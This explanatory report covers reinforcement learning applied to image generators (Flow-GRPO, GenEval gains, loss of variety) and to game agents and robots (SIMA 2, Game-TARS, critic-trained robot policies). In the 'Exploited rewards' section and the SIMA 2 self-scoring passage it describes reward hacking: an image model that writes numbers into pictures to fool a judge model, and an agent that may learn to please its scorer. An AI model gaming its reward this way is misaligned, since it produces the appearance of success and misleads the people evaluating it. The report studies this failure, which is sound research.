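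| Reward | How it scores a picture | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Measures the file after JPEG compression | Black and colleagues |
| Aesthetic score | A network trained on 176,000 human ratings predicts a rating from 1 to 10 | Black and colleagues |
| Description | A vision-language model describes the picture, and another model compares the description with the prompt | Black and colleagues |
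| Learned preference | A network trained on human judgements scores the picture and its fit to the prompt | Fan and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Object detector | A network locates objects, and a program checks their number, colour and position | Liu and colleagues |
| Text reader | A network reads the writing, and a program counts the wrong characters | Liu and colleagues |

File size is a useful test because captions rarely mention it, so users can't ask for it in a prompt. When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. Under the aesthetic reward, its pictures of animals changed from natural-looking images to artwork, probably because most of the pictures people had rated highest were artworks.

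For the description reward, the prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The original model never drew a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. Black and colleagues trained on all the combinations together, and the pictures for the dolphin prompt improved too. Pictures also improved for prompts with activities missing from the training set, such as a duck taking an exam. The training unintentionally made nearly all the pictures more like cartoons. Simple drawings may have been easier for the vision-language model to describe, or the original training data may have shown animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons.

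Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a public reward model for pictures, and added a KL penalty. They could not compute the KL divergence between the original and trained models' distributions of finished pictures, because the probability of a finished picture cannot be computed. Instead, they penalized the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which is always at least as large as that divergence.

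Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", and compared it with a model fine-tuned on 20,000 of the original model's pictures, weighted by reward. Eight people judged the results and on average preferred the pictures from reinforcement learning for both image quality and fit to the prompt. In another experiment, the original model responded to "Four roses" with pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name, but after training it drew flowers.

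Training on 183 DrawBench prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 and hardly changed the aesthetic score. On its own, the rise is weak evidence that the images improved, because ImageReward was the reward used in training. The human judgements are better evidence, though they cover only four prompts and do not compare the trained models with the original one.

### Flow matching and the need for a random sampler

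Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model in most of the later experiments, uses flow matching. Its developers mixed a real picture $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, and trained the network to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$ with a squared-error loss. If a value is 0.5 in the picture and −1 in the noise, it is −0.4 at $t = 0.6$, and its velocity is −1.5. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at $t = 1$ and moves against the predicted velocity until $t = 0$. Moving from −0.4 at $t = 0.6$ back to $t = 0$ gives −0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.5, the original value. But many pictures could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the network predicts an average velocity, so the sampler has to take many small steps, with a new prediction at each one.

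This sampler has no randomness after the starting noise, which makes it a poor fit for reinforcement learning. The model tries out too few different pictures, and the probability of each step, which GRPO's clipped ratio requires, becomes expensive to compute. Liu and colleagues therefore made every step random, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged at every noise level:

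$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of randomness, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\Delta t$ is negative because the sampler runs from $t=1$ to $t=0$. The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v$ is the network's estimate of the pure noise $x_1$. The random sampler removes more of this estimated noise than the ordinary one and adds fresh noise in its place. In the example above, an ordinary step of length 0.1 moves the value from −0.4 to −0.25. With the paper's settings, the random sampler draws the new value from a normal distribution with mean −0.19 and standard deviation 0.27.

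With very little randomness, the reward rose slowly, and with too much, the pictures became so poor that they received no reward and training failed.

The rest of the method is GRPO, applied to a group of pictures for one prompt instead of a group of programs. For a prompt that asks for four giraffes, the counting reward is 1 for four giraffes, 0.75 for three and 0.5 for two. If the four pictures in a group show four, three, three and two giraffes, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The KL penalty grows with the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original networks predict.

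Liu and colleagues made training more than four times as fast by generating the training pictures in 10 steps instead of the 40 still used with the finished model. The 10-step pictures looked worse but were good enough to compare.

DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, makes the sampler random in the same way, according to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025). *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FPO, which estimates the ratio from flow-matching losses instead of using exact probabilities.

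### GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95

GenEval is a test with 553 prompts covering six skills. An object detector checks each picture for the requested objects, and a program checks their number, colours and positions. Liu and colleagues used the same detector for the reward. They generated training prompts from GenEval's templates, left out the test prompts, and included more prompts for the model's weakest skills.

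Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. In the table, position means a spatial relation such as "left of", and attribute binding means giving each of two objects its own colour.

| Skill | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 66% | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 49% | 50% | 95% |
| Colours | 77% | 81% | 92% |
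| Position | 10% | 24% | 99% |
| Attribute binding | 19% | 52% | 86% |

The trained model improved most at counting, position and attribute binding, all of which DALL-E 2 did badly in 2022. It also beat GPT-4o's score of 0.84, but the comparison favours the trained model, which was trained on GenEval's own templates and rewarded using GenEval's own detector.

Other tests show that the model had learned more than how to score well on one benchmark. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the model's score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545, though its score for textures fell slightly. A version trained to draw two, three or four objects drew five or six correctly in 48% of attempts, up from 13%.

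Training with a text reader as the reward raised accuracy at writing a requested phrase on a sign from 59% to 92%. The reward is 1 minus the share of characters that need correcting, so writing "OPFN" for "OPEN" gives a reward of 0.75. Liu and colleagues call the detector and the text reader verifiable rewards, but unlike a unit test, both rely on trained networks that make mistakes.

### Sharpening and unlocking, skill by skill

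Researchers who study language models disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the same question for Flow-GRPO in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*. They generated 32 pictures for each GenEval prompt with the original model and 32 with the trained one, starting both from the same noise. None of the prompts had appeared in training.

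Zhang and Liu required each picture to show the exact number of objects requested, whereas GenEval accepts extra objects for most prompts. This stricter scoring lowered the original model's score from 0.64 to 0.51 and the trained model's from 0.94 to 0.91.

They called a skill unlocked if 32 attempts were not enough for the original model to match one picture from the trained model. If 32 attempts were enough, they called the skill sharpened when training raised the share of prompts solved within 32 attempts by at most two percentage points, and mixed when it raised the share by more.

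| Skill | Original, one sample | Original, within 32 | Trained, one sample | Trained, within 32 | Original samples needed to match one trained sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 | Sharpened |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 | Sharpened |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 | Sharpened |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 | Sharpened |
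| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 | Unlocked |
| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 | Mixed |

For the four sharpened skills, the original model had already solved 347 of 353 prompts within 32 attempts. Only six prompts were left on which training could have produced a new ability, so these results do not show that training can only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Without any training, a user could have had most of the gain by generating eight pictures with the original model and choosing the best with the detector. This method recovers 90% of the improvement outside spatial relations, but only 41% of the improvement on spatial relations.

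For 31 of the 100 position prompts, the original model failed in all 32 attempts at each. The trained model solved all 31 prompts, and on average 93% of its samples for them were correct. For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Conwell and Ullman had seen the same tendency towards familiar scenes in DALL-E 2. The detector found both objects in 30 of the original model's 32 pictures, but never found the dog to the right of the tie. The trained model got the arrangement right in 29 of 32 pictures.

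Whether a prompt counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. When Zhang and Liu gave the original model 128 attempts, it solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once. Its success rate for all position prompts was 89% and still rising, so with a few hundred more attempts it might have matched the trained model's 94%.

A stronger argument for unlocking is that a position prompt's original success rate hardly affected its final one. Position prompts that the original model had never solved ended at 93% success, and those it had solved 9 to 16 times in 32 ended at 95%. For the other five skills, the figures were 31% and 93%. If training had only made each prompt's rare successes more common, position prompts with no successes should also have lagged behind.

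Attribute binding shows some of both effects. The trained model solved nine of the ten prompts that the original had never solved, but on average it succeeded at those ten in only 24% of samples. Under GenEval's looser rule, this skill counts as sharpened.

### One network for all prompts

Zhang and Liu explain the difference by what the model can learn from a group of pictures. Every picture in a group may fail on a hard prompt, but the reward gives partial credit, so the model can still learn to draw both objects. It learns nothing about their arrangement, because all wrong arrangements earn the same score. Training also can't make the samples more varied on a hard prompt, because the network controls only the mean of each step and the developers fix the spread.

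But a single network handles every prompt. If the model fails at many position prompts for the same reason, such as giving too little weight to the words "left of", training on a success with one prompt changes parameters that the others also use. This would also explain the dolphin on its bike. Position prompts were well suited to this sharing because the model failed at many of them in similar ways, it succeeded 16% of the time, and they made up 41% of its training samples.

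The result was different for a mistake about one phrase, "a purple bear". The original model drew purple toys, which the detector rejected because it classified them as teddy bears. After training with the KL penalty, the model still drew toys and passed 0 of 32 times. A version trained without the penalty drew purple animals and passed all 32 times. Zhang and Liu concluded that the penalty had kept the model from changing its original interpretation. A toy bear is also a reasonable answer to the prompt, so here the penalty kept the model from adapting to a quirk of the detector.

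To test how well learning transfers between objects, Zhang and Liu trained their own version on position prompts with 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object. They then tested it on prompts with those objects and on prompts with objects missing from the training set.

| Training pictures generated | All prompts, familiar objects | All prompts, both objects new | Never-solved prompts, familiar objects | Never-solved prompts, both objects new |
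|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 13% |

After 26,000 pictures, training had helped about as much as giving the original model one extra attempt, for both familiar and new objects. Results on prompts that the original had never solved improved later, mostly when both objects were familiar. Training on the exact prompt did not seem to matter, since by 78,000 pictures the model did as well on nine untrained prompts with familiar objects as on 50 it had trained on. Zhang and Liu inferred that, at this scale, the model learned to place particular objects rather than learning a general concept of "left of" all at once.

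The gap may narrow with longer training. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues also trained on 60 kinds of object, and their model's position score on the other 20 kinds rose from 26% to 84%. The two tests used different prompts and scoring rules, so the figures are not directly comparable. Zhang and Liu had one graphics card and generated 64 pictures per round, while the released Flow-GRPO configuration uses 32 cards and generates 1,152 pictures per round.

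Zhang and Liu's recent preprint covers one base model and one algorithm, and they did only one training run for each experiment. They used the same detector to supply the reward and to evaluate every picture, with no human check. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the experiment code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under their direction. The comparisons between released models are stronger evidence than the training experiments, because other researchers can download the same models and repeat the comparisons.

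### Exploited rewards

Black and colleagues trained a model on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and it learned to exploit the reward by writing the number in the picture. One result showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The exploit worked because the vision-language model that described the pictures relied more on the writing than on the animals. CLIP had similarly mistaken an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. Black and colleagues also tried rewarding large files, and the model ended up producing pure noise, which compresses badly.

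They used no KL penalty and chose, by eye, the last version whose images still looked good. Using ImageReward on the four prompts from *DPOK*, they got higher rewards than Fan and colleagues had with a penalty. For the prompt about wolves, though, the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. Fan and colleagues found that removing the penalty from their own method led to over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

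Liu and colleagues compared models trained with and without the penalty. Both earned the same reward, reaching 0.95 on GenEval. On other prompts, however, DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on a language model works much like stopping training early. Liu and colleagues disagree for image generators, because with the right penalty their model reached the same reward with better pictures, though it needed longer training. The two groups also measured quality differently, so both results may be right. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw their model occasionally exploit the reward on some prompts.

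### Less varied pictures

Training with a reward can also make a model's pictures less varied. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on learned human preferences without a KL penalty, its pictures from different starting noise became nearly identical, although their measured quality did not fall. They reported that the penalty prevented this.

The penalty did not fully preserve variety in the model trained on GenEval. Zhang and Liu generated eight pictures for each of 200 prompts and measured the average distance between their embeddings. The distance was 0.36 for the original model and 0.24 for the one trained with the penalty. Among correct pictures alone, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the decline was not due only to the trained model producing fewer failed pictures, which vary more than correct ones. For position prompts, the trained model tended to repeat one layout, with the two objects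 apart on a plain background.

Without the penalty, every picture had the same pale background. Scores by skill were about the same with or without the penalty, but without it the success rate on ten prompts fell more than ten percentage points below the original model's. With the penalty, this happened on only one prompt. The original model drew "a cow and a horse" correctly in 9 of 32 attempts. The model trained with the penalty did so in 30, and the model trained without it in 3.

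At the end of 2025, researchers proposed further remedies, including DiverseGRPO and GARDO, which add variety to the reward or to the penalty. Zhang and Liu mention these methods but did not test them. Their own results suggest two other options. The trained model stores its changes in a small set of added parameters, which a developer can apply at partial strength. At half strength, the model solved 59% of position prompts with one sample and 96% within 16. This might keep more of the original variety, but Zhang and Liu measured only success rates at half strength. For the sharpened skills, developers can instead generate several pictures with the original model and use the detector to choose one. This avoids the loss of variety but takes more computation for every request.

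### Use in released products

All these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion that researchers can download and retrain, so they provide little evidence about how companies train their products. Zhang and Liu call reinforcement learning "a standard way" to improve image generators that use flow matching, but the examples they cite are research methods.

Some links between this research and products are public. According to Fan and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion used an aesthetic predictor to filter out low-quality training pictures, so a learned score shaped the model before anyone used one as a reward. Liu and colleagues took their formula for text accuracy from a 2025 report on Seedream 2.0, ByteDance's image generator. Several members of Liu's team worked at Kuaishou, the company behind the video generator Kling. They described video as future work, so their paper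 is not evidence that Kuaishou had trained Kling with a reward.

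## SIMA 2 and robots that learn from their own attempts

In the experiments on image generators, researchers applied a reward to a model that could already generate images. Developers of game-playing agents and robots now similarly start with a model trained on text and pictures from the web, train it to act by imitation, and then let it improve through its own attempts. In 2022, DeepMind instead trained Gato from random parameters on text, photographs, games and robot recordings in a single run.

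### From Gato to vision-language-action models

An agent with no prior knowledge can hardly learn a modern game from rewards alone. At 20 frames per second, a Minecraft player must hold down the attack button for 60 frames in a row to get a single log. An agent that pressed the button in a random half of the frames would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. Imitation avoids this problem, but agents trained from scratch tended to fail outside the settings they had learned in.

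*SIMA 2* (2025), a paper by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, says researchers dealt with this in stages. They first gave agents image networks and text embeddings already trained on other data. Later they fine-tuned a complete image-and-text model to output actions. The best-known early example is RT-2, a robot controller from Google DeepMind in 2023. Its developers called the design a vision-language-action model and wanted to transfer knowledge from the web to robot control. A robot that had never practiced picking up toy dinosaurs might still pick the right toy if its model had learned from captioned pictures of dinosaurs.

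The first SIMA ("scalable instructable multiworld agent"), from 2024, had pretrained image networks but learned language from scratch. It could therefore follow only instructions made of words that people had used to describe its training recordings, and it couldn't write replies.

### How SIMA 2 plays a game

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family. It receives the instruction and the picture on the screen, but none of the game's internal data. It can use 96 keys, click the mouse and move the pointer.

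Gato reserved a range of token numbers for motor commands, whereas SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which ordinary software converts into key presses and mouse movements. The model can also write replies to the user or reason in text before it acts. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that the target was the red house down the street and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay data was in English.

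The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and three research environments. Most of the gameplay data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, though such descriptions don't always capture what the players had intended. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. These recordings contain little reasoning or conversation, so the researchers had the larger Gemini Pro model write some for a small number of good examples.

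The SIMA Team also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3's pretraining data when it trained InstructGPT. Key presses are very different from the text and pictures Gemini learned from, and earlier researchers had found that training only on actions could destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. The team called the mixture crucial for preserving Gemini's vision, dialogue and reasoning, but did not publish results for a version trained without it.

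After this supervised stage, the researchers trained SIMA 2 using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checked for success, for instance by looking for an on-screen message that the player had picked up wood. Contractors suggested many of the tasks after exploring a randomly chosen place in a game. The researchers kept only tasks that a person could finish within the time limit, and added questions about what was on the screen. They did not report how often SIMA 2 succeeded in games before this stage, so how much reinforcement learning contributed to the final results is unknown.

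### Success rates in familiar and new games

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). SIMA 1's 31% comes from a new and much harder set of tests, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025). On many of these tests, the agent now has to recognise that it has finished and stop.

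The small gap between SIMA 2 and human players needs careful interpretation because the humans did better without time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and although the players knew the games, they often ran out of time because they were slow to start or had trouble with the controls. SIMA 2 came closest to people at handling objects and interacting with things in the game. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, means crouching downwind of it and attacking quickly, then chasing it if it runs.

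SIMA 2 was tested on two games that were new to it, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024. In both, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 completed two (collecting dirt and fighting a spider) and SIMA 2 completed 26. Each kind had 15 versions, so completing a kind does not mean the agent succeeded at it reliably.

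People also find these tasks hard at first. The researchers recruited players who had never tried either game and counted only their first attempts, because players improved greatly within two or three tasks. The players succeeded at about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warned against comparing these results directly with SIMA 2's, since people mostly failed because they ran out of time and the agent mostly failed because it explored badly.

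Minecraft also wasn't entirely new to SIMA 2. The web has many guides to the game, and Gemini had probably learned from a lot of them. The Minecraft result is therefore a good test of whether knowledge from text can help an agent act, but a weaker test of how it handles an unfamiliar world. ASKA is a better test of how an agent handles unfamiliar worlds because the game is so recent.

Pretraining on the web helps an agent that has learned to act, but it doesn't teach a model which keys to press. Without any gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the researchers had put considerable effort into the prompts.

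### The cost to Gemini's other abilities

The SIMA Team also gave SIMA 2 three tests unrelated to games. The table shows the change from the original Gemini model's score, as a percentage of that score.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

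The researchers called these losses minor. That is fair for programming, but a model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would now answer about 48%. They also wrote that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. Overall, the results support this, since performance in mathematics recovered somewhat, but the loss in programming doubled. SIMA 2 kept most of Gemini's abilities, and its losses resemble the alignment tax OpenAI had found in InstructGPT.

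SIMA 2 also gives up some capability for speed. It uses Flash-Lite, which is less capable than Gemini Pro, because an agent in a live game can't wait for a slow model. The researchers therefore also tried the two together. Gemini Pro periodically reviewed the recent video, wrote an instruction for SIMA 2 and updated a written summary that served as its memory. The pair built a campfire by following a diagram. They also remembered and obeyed a request to do the opposite of every later instruction.

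### Self-generated tasks and rewards

Every checkable task needs a program to check it, which somebody has to write, and a new game has no such programs. To let SIMA 2 practise anyway, the SIMA Team used Gemini to set the tasks and judge the results:

1. A Gemini model receives the current state of the game and suggests a task that SIMA 2 can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, following a written guide that also penalises unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
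4. The researchers add the scored attempt to a collection and train SIMA 2 on it, then repeat the process with the improved agent.

The model that sets tasks can use earlier scores to concentrate on weak skills. In ASKA, SIMA 2 had trouble with the crafting menu, which looks quite different from those in its training games, but learned to use it after a lot of practice.

The researchers first tried the method on a fixed list of ASKA tasks, such as picking berries, putting out a campfire and opening a particular menu. At the start, SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

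This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the Gemini model that scored the final attempts also supplied the training reward. SIMA 2 may have learned partly to get higher scores from that model without doing the tasks better, as text assistants did with their reward models. The researchers had adjusted the scoring guide to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but a later agent's attempts can differ from those videos. They also tested SIMA 2 on the tasks it had practised.

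The second experiment avoids the first of these problems because it measured progress in the game itself. SIMA 2 practised ASKA on tasks that Gemini had set, then played the early stages of a new game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had not trained on any human recordings of ASKA, but a person told it what to do next during the test.

Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generates realistic 3D scenes that a user can move through. SIMA 2 practised finding things in generated cities, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on most of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Gemini scored these attempts too.

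The agent's scores rose gradually over repeated rounds of training, and nothing in the method prevents an old mistake from returning. The experiments therefore don't support SiliconANGLE's description of an agent that won't make the same mistake twice. The SIMA Team suggested that the agent could keep inventing and learning tasks endlessly, but tested it only in ASKA and on a limited set of generated scenes.

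### Game-TARS and large-scale imitation

A few weeks before Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, researchers at ByteDance described *Game-TARS* (2025), an agent that learned its wide range of skills mainly by imitation. It also starts from a pretrained image-and-text model and uses only a keyboard and mouse. Its training data totaled more than 500 billion tokens and included over 20,000 hours of recorded games.

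Copying a keyboard player poses an odd problem. When recordings contain an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, more than 90% of the actions are the same as the one before, because people hold keys down. An agent could therefore predict most of the data correctly by repeating its last action forever. The ByteDance researchers reduced the weight of repeated actions in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k_t-1}\,\log P(a_t \mid H_t).$$

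Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $H_t$ is everything that came before it and $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row, including the current one, that the player has taken the same action. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the first step of a key press has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4. A key held for 20 steps then has a total weight of about 2 instead of 20, so the steps where the player changes action matter far more.

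The researchers also asked players to say what they were thinking as they played, and used the transcripts to teach the model to reason at important moments. Later in training, they selected some of the model's own outputs, mainly to teach it when reasoning was worth the time.

*Game-TARS* reports about twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, and results close to those of new human players in unfamiliar 3D web games. The agent also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet at shooting games. That last result is weak evidence for comparing imitation with rewards, because those three are general models. Such models can play very badly without gameplay training, as Gemini did when it scored 7.0% in the SIMA tests.

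The amount of training data mattered a great deal. With less than 10 billion tokens, the agent did no better in Minecraft than agents that use higher-level commands, such as dragging an item from one point to another. But recordings of plain key presses and mouse movements have the same format in every game, so developers can keep adding more data.

SIMA 2 and Game-TARS differ in their models, data and tests, so comparing them can't show how much an agent improves by learning from its own attempts. Measuring that improvement requires an experiment in which all the versions being compared start from the same agent.

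### Three ways to use a robot's attempts

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, ran such an experiment with a simulated robot. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which succeeded about 30% of the time at picking up household objects in simulated homes. In each round, the robot made 20 attempts at every training task, and the researchers used the results to improve the model. Most runs had ten rounds.

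In the simplest method, the researchers kept only the successful attempts and fine-tuned the policy to reproduce them, much as DeepMind had filtered Gato's recordings. This treats every action in a successful attempt as good, including any clumsy ones, and the policy learns nothing from failures.

The other two methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how well things will go after a particular action. The robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds, so a good action is one that leads to success soon. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for an action with a target based on what happened next:

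$$y = r + \gamma\,V(s', c).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the new situation, $c$ is the task and $V(s', c)$ is the current estimate of how well the robot will do from there. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.995, gives later rewards slightly less weight. Suppose the gripper moves towards a cup, and the estimate for the new situation is −40, which corresponds to about 45 more steps. The target is −1 + 0.995 × (−40) = −40.8. If the critic had given that movement a score of −50, training raises the score. In practice the researchers scored short sequences of actions this way, not single steps. The critic learns from both failed and successful attempts, and can tell good movements from bad ones within the same attempt.

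| Method | What training changes | What the robot does in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successes | The whole policy | Carries out the first actions it generates |
| Choosing with a critic | The critic only | Generates 32 options and carries out the one with the highest score |
| Training against the critic | The critic and the part of the policy that generates movements | Carries out the first actions it generates |

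To train the policy against the critic, the researchers took a situation from an earlier attempt, generated 32 possible movements and had the critic score them all. They then updated the policy much as GRPO does, except that the robot doesn't have to carry out the movements for them to be scored. Because the policy generates movements by flow matching, they adapted the sampler and the update as Flow-GRPO does. They also kept a term that trains the policy to copy successes, which made training more stable.

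### New rooms and new objects

All three methods helped on the tasks the robot practised. When it trained on several tasks at once, choosing with a critic beat copying by 15 to 21 percentage points, and training against the critic beat copying by 43 to 50.

Korniak and colleagues then tested the robot on tasks it had not practised, where its success rate started at about 30%. With enough variety in training, the critic-based methods raised that rate by up to 58 percentage points, to roughly 88%, for familiar objects in new rooms, and by up to 39 points, to roughly 68%, for objects that had not appeared in training. Training against the critic gave the larger gains overall.

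Copying successes could also help in new rooms. When the robot practised with one kind of object in 16 rooms, this raised its success rate in other rooms by 31 points, close to the 36.5 points from choosing with a critic. But after training on 64 tasks, the robot was 10.6 points worse at picking up unfamiliar objects than before it had practised.

Part of that loss may come from how much of the network each method changed. Copying changed all of it, while training against the critic left the large image-and-text part unchanged. When the researchers restricted copying to the part that generates movements, the loss on new objects shrank to 2.2 points, but most of the benefit on practised tasks also disappeared. Changing fewer parameters therefore protects the model's earlier abilities, but it doesn't explain why the critic-based methods improved on them.

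Using a critic to choose movements doesn't change the policy, so the robot can only make movements that the original policy could have generated. Its gains must come from choosing better ones more consistently. This is sharpening applied to each step, and the gains can add up over a long task, as with coding agents.

Some failures don't show up in the averages. Wine bottles were not among the training objects, and after training against the critic, the robot lifted them in only 9% to 12% of attempts in the two largest experiments, well below the original policy's rate. Using a critic to choose actions instead gave a 44% success rate on the same bottles. Changing the policy allows larger improvements, but it can also damage skills that the training tasks don't exercise.

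### The variety of training tasks

The number of tasks mattered as much as the method. With all three methods, practising a single task made the robot worse at picking up other objects. It improved on new objects only as the researchers added more tasks, up to 144 (12 kinds of object in 12 rooms each).

They also varied rooms and objects separately. Practising in more rooms mostly helped robots in new rooms. Even after practising in 16 rooms, a robot that had handled only one kind of object hardly improved with others. Practising with more kinds of object eventually helped with both new rooms and new objects. A new room mainly changes what the cameras show, whereas a new object can require a different grip.

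The improvement spread mostly to similar objects. Practice with spatulas seems to have helped with forks and knives, which need a similar grasp. The robot that chose with a critic did better with wine bottles and perfume atomisers once the training set included soap dispensers and salt shakers. Zhang and Liu saw a similar pattern in image generators.

Such learning does not always carry over to other tasks. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that differ much more in their goals and movements, practicing up to 64 tasks did not improve the robot's performance on tasks it had not practiced. Copying successes made it considerably worse at those tasks, while choosing with a critic did little harm. The researchers did not try training against the critic on LIBERO.

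However, when the critic chose the actions, practising 16 tasks in one run took 2.9 times fewer training steps than practising them in 16 separate runs to reach a similar improvement. Robots trained on only one task were slightly better at that task.

### From simulation to physical robots

Korniak and colleagues ran all these experiments in simulation, and SIMA 2 has acted only in games and generated worlds. Gato stacked blocks with a real robot arm in 2022, which was a more demanding test in that respect.

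Practice takes less time and labor in a simulator than on a real robot. The largest experiments with a critic used 15 rounds of 20 attempts at each of 144 tasks, or 43,200 attempts. If each took 30 seconds on a real robot, that would be 360 hours of movement, plus the time someone would need to put the objects back. It is also possible to check reliably in a simulator whether the robot has lifted a cup. A real robot would probably need a camera and a learned judge for this, and the policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

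Speed is another obstacle. Generating and scoring 32 options took about half a second on a data-centre graphics card, three and a half times as long as generating one. The researchers thought eight options would suit a real robot better, since eight take 1.6 times as long as one and work almost as well as 32. Training against the critic avoids the delay, because the robot then generates only one option.

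Google DeepMind presents SIMA 2 as a step towards robots. According to SiliconANGLE, Google DeepMind engineer Frederic Besse told reporters that a robot needs a high-level understanding of the world and also has to control its joints and wheels. SIMA 2 addresses the first need. It has no joints to control, and it has trouble with precise actions even when using a mouse and keyboard. Google DeepMind says it also struggles with long, multi-step tasks, has a short memory and has difficulty interpreting complex 3D scenes.

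Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not worked well, and that playing in real time from the screen alone is "hard mode". He was open to the idea that it could help robots, but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games" (NYU Tandon, *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*).
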